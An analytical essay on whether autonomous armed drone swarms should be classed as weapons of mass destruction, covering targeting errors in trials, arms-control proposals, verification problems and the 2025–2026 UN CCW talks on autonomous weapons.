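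In a Swarm Forge trial in June 2026, drones had to separate military from civilian vehicles in a realistic setting. Some of them proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations, and the human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they learned to identify white Toyota Hilux trucks in the desert. InternetUA does not give an error rate, so the trial can't show how common such mistakes are. The trial still supports Kallenborn's premise, because telling two kinds of vehicle apart should be easier than deciding whether a wounded man is still fighting.

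### How one drone's mistake can spread

In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the lawyer Jimena Viveros Álvarez describes a danger specific to swarms, which is that one drone's error can spread to the rest. If one drone mistakes a school bus for a target and shares that classification, the others may accept it and attack other school buses, whereas a lone drone with the same fault would hit only one.

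Drones can also repeat an error without communicating. If they all run the same software, trained on the same images, and one misidentifies a white pickup, many others are likely to do the same. Soldiers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one because their habits differ.

Communication could also catch errors, if the designers require several drones to agree before any of them attacks. Suppose each drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a military one. If two drones erred independently, both would misjudge the same civilian vehicle only once in 10,000 cases. If they always made the same mistakes, the rate would stay at one in a hundred. Real swarms would probably fall between these cases, so the benefit depends on how different the drones' sensors, viewpoints and software are.

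### Warships, a tank and an attacker who does not care

A swarm that attacks only warships on the open ocean is a difficult case for Kallenborn. No trees or buildings hide the targets, and a warship's size and guns help distinguish it from a merchant ship. He accepts that telling military from civilian targets is easier there, though still a major challenge, and that the risk to civilians is low wherever few of them are present. But he cautions that a mobile weapon might not stay where its users sent it. A short range or a reliable software boundary would reduce that risk. A swarm confined like this would still be armed, mobile and self-targeting, but its users could direct it at military objectives. If such a swarm is feasible, AFADS are not inherently indiscriminate as a class, and the charge applies only to those meant for places where civilians live.

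Drones can fly the last part of an attack autonomously while a person still chooses the target, as Auterion showed in a demonstration on a Maryland farm that Bloomberg reported in August 2026. Five small quadcopters took off at the far end of a field from a working Cold War-era British tank. The operator used a handheld screen to mark five points on the tank in the lead drone's camera image, then pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own point, and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They hit its side one after another, carrying chalk charges instead of explosives.

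The drones had to track the tank but did not have to decide whether it was a lawful target, so they were not an AFADS. The operator could still have chosen wrongly, and a civilian could have come near the tank during the final approach, but both risks also exist with ordinary guided missiles. The demonstration also weakens the argument that swarms would overload a human operator, because one decision covered all five drones. In a live-fire test by Auterion (2026) in January, one operator commanded three drones against three separate targets. Separate targets are harder to supervise because each needs its own check, but a person can still check three.

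Kallenborn cites the bombing of Dresden and the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons as evidence that some states will accept or even seek civilian deaths. Such a state might leave out software for sparing civilians, especially if it slowed the swarm down. But the swarm would then be indiscriminate because of its user's choice, and the same user could also break the law with artillery.

Better recognition could make this attacker more dangerous. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are frightening because they identify their victims accurately. Russell's worry about cheap, selective killing would therefore remain even if Kallenborn's premise that recognition is poor were false.

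### Whether the premise could lapse

The main objection to the premise that autonomous swarms cannot tell soldiers from civilians is that it depends on the current state of technology. In his study, Kallenborn calls AFADS indiscriminate "in the near term" and allows that future advances may change this. In his Modern War Institute article, he calls them "inherently" unable to distinguish, though he again allows that near-human AI might do it. The evidence supports the study's narrower claim. A software update could improve a swarm's recognition without any change to the drones, whereas no update will stop gas from drifting. One swarm could then count as a WMD while another that looks identical does not.

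Kallenborn could reply that governments have to deal with weapons as they are, and that some states will not wait for better software. This is a good reason to restrict AFADS now, but a weaker reason to permanently class them with nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear how accurate a swarm would have to be. Kallenborn requires it to distinguish "adequately" but sets no standard, while Arkin compares robots with human soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake. A large swarm could do a lot of harm even with a low error rate. If one in every thousand attacks hit a civilian by mistake, 10,000 attacks would produce ten such errors. The published trials do not show whether soldiers would do better in the same battle.

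Viveros Álvarez, who was working at Mexico's Supreme Court and sat on a UN advisory body on AI, makes an argument that seems less likely to become outdated: no operator could meaningfully control a swarm of thousands of drones, however good the drones are. Viveros Álvarez concludes that such swarms are inherently indiscriminate and also disproportionate, meaning that they would cause excessive civilian harm for the military advantage gained. Viveros Álvarez also rejects the idea that AI could distinguish soldiers from civilians, arguing that it is too biased, brittle and unpredictable, and that a swarm relying on it would never pass the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons.

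Losing control of individual drones makes an attack indiscriminate only if the drones then choose targets badly, and how badly they choose may change as the technology does. The legal argument also confuses the two meanings of "indiscriminate". Viveros Álvarez cites Article 51(4)(a), which concerns attacks not directed at a military objective, but a claim about the nature of a weapon belongs under (b) or (c). The number of drones alone also cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate, because that depends on the expected harm and advantage of the particular attack.

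Viveros Álvarez also argues that using any WMD would satisfy the contextual elements of crimes against humanity, even in peacetime. Those elements require a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population. A swarm sent to massacre a town could meet that test, but an attack on a fleet at sea would not meet it just because it used thousands of drones.

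## Arms-control proposals and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Kallenborn wants governments to treat AFADS as weapons of mass destruction because states have accepted much tighter limits on WMD than on other weapons. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By contrast, Kallenborn pointed out in 2020 that 32 states, including China, Russia and the United States, were still outside the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

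Classifying a weapon as a WMD may do less to restrict it than the comparison suggests. The great powers gave up chemical and biological weapons that their armies found hard to use, but five of them kept their nuclear weapons. Many armies want swarms and would still want them if they were classified as WMD.

### What the label would change in law

Most WMD treaties would not apply to AFADS, even if governments classified them as WMD. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals and the Biological Weapons Convention covers germs and toxins, so neither applies to a drone carrying explosives.

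Classifying drone swarms as WMD would matter for the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which keep WMD out of certain places without defining the term. Article IV of the space treaty forbids states to put WMD into orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies or anywhere else in space. It also bans testing weapons of any type on celestial bodies, so the classification would make most difference in orbit. Kallenborn describes the treaty more narrowly, as a ban on placing WMD on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and says that START, a later American-Russian treaty that expired in 2009, extended the ban to partial orbits of the Earth.

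The Seabed Treaty bans states from placing WMD on or under the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. If an AFADS counted as a WMD, fixing one to the seabed beyond that zone would violate the treaty, but operating one in the water above would not.

A ban on swarms in orbit or on the deep seabed would do little to protect civilians, because hardly any are there. Kallenborn argues that keeping swarms off the seabed could instead protect submarines that carry nuclear missiles. He also recognises that swarms could be very useful in both places because they need no life support, so a state that wanted them there might abandon the treaties. That would make it easier to put nuclear weapons there too. Kallenborn concludes that states may have to accept the limits on swarms, but others could see the same risk as a reason not to extend the treaties to them.

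### Whether the label would change the response to an attack

Kallenborn expects the label to affect how the public and politicians react when a state uses an AFADS. He cites the 2012 Washington Post poll in which far more Americans supported military involvement in Syria if its government used chemical weapons. Support was highest, at 70%, if Syria lost control of those weapons. But the poll measured feelings about chemical weapons, which people have regarded with horror since the First World War. It can't show that officials would make people feel the same about explosive drones by putting them in the same category.

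Politicians have responded inconsistently even to chemical weapons. President Barack Obama declared their use in Syria a "red line" in 2012 but did not carry out strikes, while Donald Trump ordered strikes in 2017 and 2018.

The WMD label could also make it easier to start a war on false grounds. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by pointing to WMD stockpiles that turned out not to exist. An accusation about an AFADS could be even harder to check. A chemical attack leaves residues that a laboratory can identify, but a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person approved the strike.

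In his Modern War Institute article, Kallenborn asks governments to debate in advance when the use of an AFADS would justify military intervention. He suggests that an attack by 10,000 drones on civilians might justify it, but that an attack by two drones on a military base during a war probably should not. He doubts that anyone can set an exact threshold, and he wants governments to consider sanctions and other measures short of force. The examples are sensible, but they depend on the scale of the attack and who the victims are. An attack on the same civilians by 10,000 drones with human pilots would be an equally strong case for intervention.

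### A declaration and export controls

Kallenborn proposes that the United States formally declare AFADS to be WMD, which he hopes would encourage an international norm against them. The declaration would require few resources, but the space and seabed treaties would cover AFADS only if the other parties accepted the US classification. The United States, which is developing swarms itself, would also have to reverse its position that no new type of WMD has appeared since 1948.

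He also wants export controls to cover AFADS. By a count he cites, 95 countries already had military drones, and shops sell simple ones, so it is too late to stop drones from spreading. Export controls would have to focus on the software and communications equipment that turn drones into a swarm. Much of the knowledge needed to build swarms has also spread. In 2013 the researcher Timothy Chung identified 13 test beds for swarms, most of them at universities. Controls might still slow the spread of reliable military software, which needs far more testing than software for a demonstration.

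Another possible model is Security Council Resolution 1540, which Kallenborn counts among the successes of WMD arms control. Since 2004 it has required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups, partly through criminal laws and export controls. It already covers uncrewed systems specially designed to deliver those weapons, but not a swarm with ordinary explosives. Calling such a swarm a WMD would not change this, because the resolution lists the three types of weapon it covers. The Security Council would have to adopt new wording, which any permanent member could veto. Governments would then have to decide which software to control, even though rescue teams and armies can use the same program to divide a search area among drones.

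### A cap on the number of drones

Kallenborn has also considered a treaty restricting swarms of more than 1,000 drones. He admits that a country might respond by building a swarm of 999, but argues that the treaty would still reduce the risk of a 10,000-drone swarm and make it easier for armies to plan their defences.

A country could get round a cap by launching ten swarms of 999 drones at once. They would count as separate swarms as long as they did not communicate with each other, which depends on their software. The threshold of a thousand drones is also arbitrary. The modelling that Kallenborn calls for could lead to a "swarm score" that combined the number of armed drones with the type of weapon each carried, so five hundred drones with large missiles might score higher than a thousand with grenade-sized charges. A score would be harder to get round than a simple cap, but it would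 give negotiators more to disagree about and inspectors more to check.

A cap agreed soon would not require anyone to give anything up, because the swarms reported so far have well under 1,000 drones.

### How to verify autonomy

Inspectors can count drones, but they cannot tell by looking whether a drone needs human permission to attack. Kallenborn expects verification to be very difficult because full autonomy "exists primarily in code". An army could also change the code to remove the need for human approval as soon as the inspectors left.

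He suggests adapting ideas from work on autonomous weapons in general. States could build control systems that require operators to prove their identity, keep the authorisation to fire separate from the rest of the network, and share methods for operating safely. Separate authorisation looks the most useful of these for inspectors if it relies on a physical component they can examine. However, it would require a working link to a person, which an enemy could jam.

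Without a treaty, the only specific limits on autonomy are those that states set for themselves. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves for the operator (Sari, 2026). But the directive does not cap the size of a swarm, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without consulting other countries.

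### Swarms in the UN draft

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with five protocols, each on a particular category of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2017, Russell showed diplomats at a CCW meeting *Slaughterbots*, a film depicting attacks by drone swarms.

Calling AFADS weapons of mass destruction (WMD) could complicate efforts to regulate them under a treaty on conventional weapons, because a government that wanted to delay the talks could argue that WMD belong in another forum. The UN commission that defined WMD in 1948 did so to separate them from the conventional arms it was responsible for. The problem is more political than legal, because the convention does not define "conventional" and its parties can agree on a protocol on autonomous weapons without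 deciding whether any of them are WMD.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the contents of a possible agreement. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not mention swarms, but several clauses would apply to them. It prohibits the use of a LAWS if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. It also says that states should:

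- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a LAWS can make autonomously;
- prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

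A limit on the number of attacks would work better for swarms than a cap on the number of drones, because adding drones would not allow more attacks. However, the draft gives no figure, and the limit would mean little if each drone counted as a separate weapon system, since a thousand drones allowed one attack each could still make a thousand attacks.

The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, makes it easier to treat a swarm as one system. It describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording is looser. In a network,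 one sensor may find a target, another part may confirm it and a third may attack. These roles can change from moment to moment, so nobody can say in advance exactly which parts make up the weapon. Sari is writing about networks generally, but the description fits a swarm in which some drones scout and others carry weapons, so an unarmed scout might need the same legal review as a weapon.

According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that whether a system is a LAWS depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A swarm that can attack without permission would therefore be a LAWS even if its operators always approve its targets. Inspectors would need to know what the swarm's software could do, but not how an army had used the swarm in battle.

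The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" that military personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation. The five drones that attacked a tank in Auterion's demonstration would probably fall outside the definition because the operator had chosen the tank, but a swarm told to attack any tank it found would fall within it. It is less clear whether the exception would apply if a commander picked out an enemy brigade and sent a thousand drones to find its soldiers. If it did, a very large swarm could select which people to kill without counting as a LAWS.

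### A partial ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted stricter rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a response to a July draft of the report, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus that had temporarily carried soldiers, because it might be back in civilian use by the time of the attack. The ICRC said that the restriction to objects that are military by nature had been in earlier drafts but was missing from the July draft.

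Together, the two rules would partially ban AFADS. An army could use a swarm against warships on the open ocean but not against infantry or a crowd. This seems a better dividing line for swarms than the WMD label, because it does not depend on a casualty threshold or on how well the software recognises civilians. Inspectors would still have to find out what a swarm's software treats as a target.

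The December draft contains no inspection system. States would review their own weapons, voluntarily exchange information about those reviews and investigate their own incidents. Just before the group adopted the final report, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors would probably need both to verify a limit on autonomy.

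Treaty supporters were disappointed by the final report but willing to build on it. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### The decision of November 2026

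The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

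At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had said that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions or restrictions, that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. These remarks appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, China and Britain spoke of a new mandate that could win wide agreement, but did not commit themselves to a binding treaty. In November, the United States was among the countries that opposed a mandate to negotiate such a treaty, according to a Swiss news report excerpted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

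*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night of talks. Its publisher, Lex International, favours a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal already left open whether the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

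States now have until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. They have not decided whether it will be legally binding or what it will contain, so it may not include the draft clauses that would limit swarms.

Accounts of the outcome differed sharply. The Guardian called it a collapse, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), while the Swiss foreign ministry called it a "significant step forward". ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass "half full or half empty".

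Both descriptions have some basis. The new mandate is progress because it has experts work on the instrument itself, while the previous one asked them only to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But most of the countries that spoke wanted negotiations on binding law, and they didn't get them. The new mandate also keeps the consensus rule, so Russia or the United States can block a binding agreement in 2028 as well.

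Løvold concludes that states serious about regulating these weapons will have to do so outside the CCW. Russia says that would be counterproductive. No single country could veto a separate treaty, and supporters of the landmine ban succeeded by taking that route. But the major military powers, which are among the countries developing the largest swarms, stayed out of the landmine treaty and could also stay out of one on autonomous weapons.
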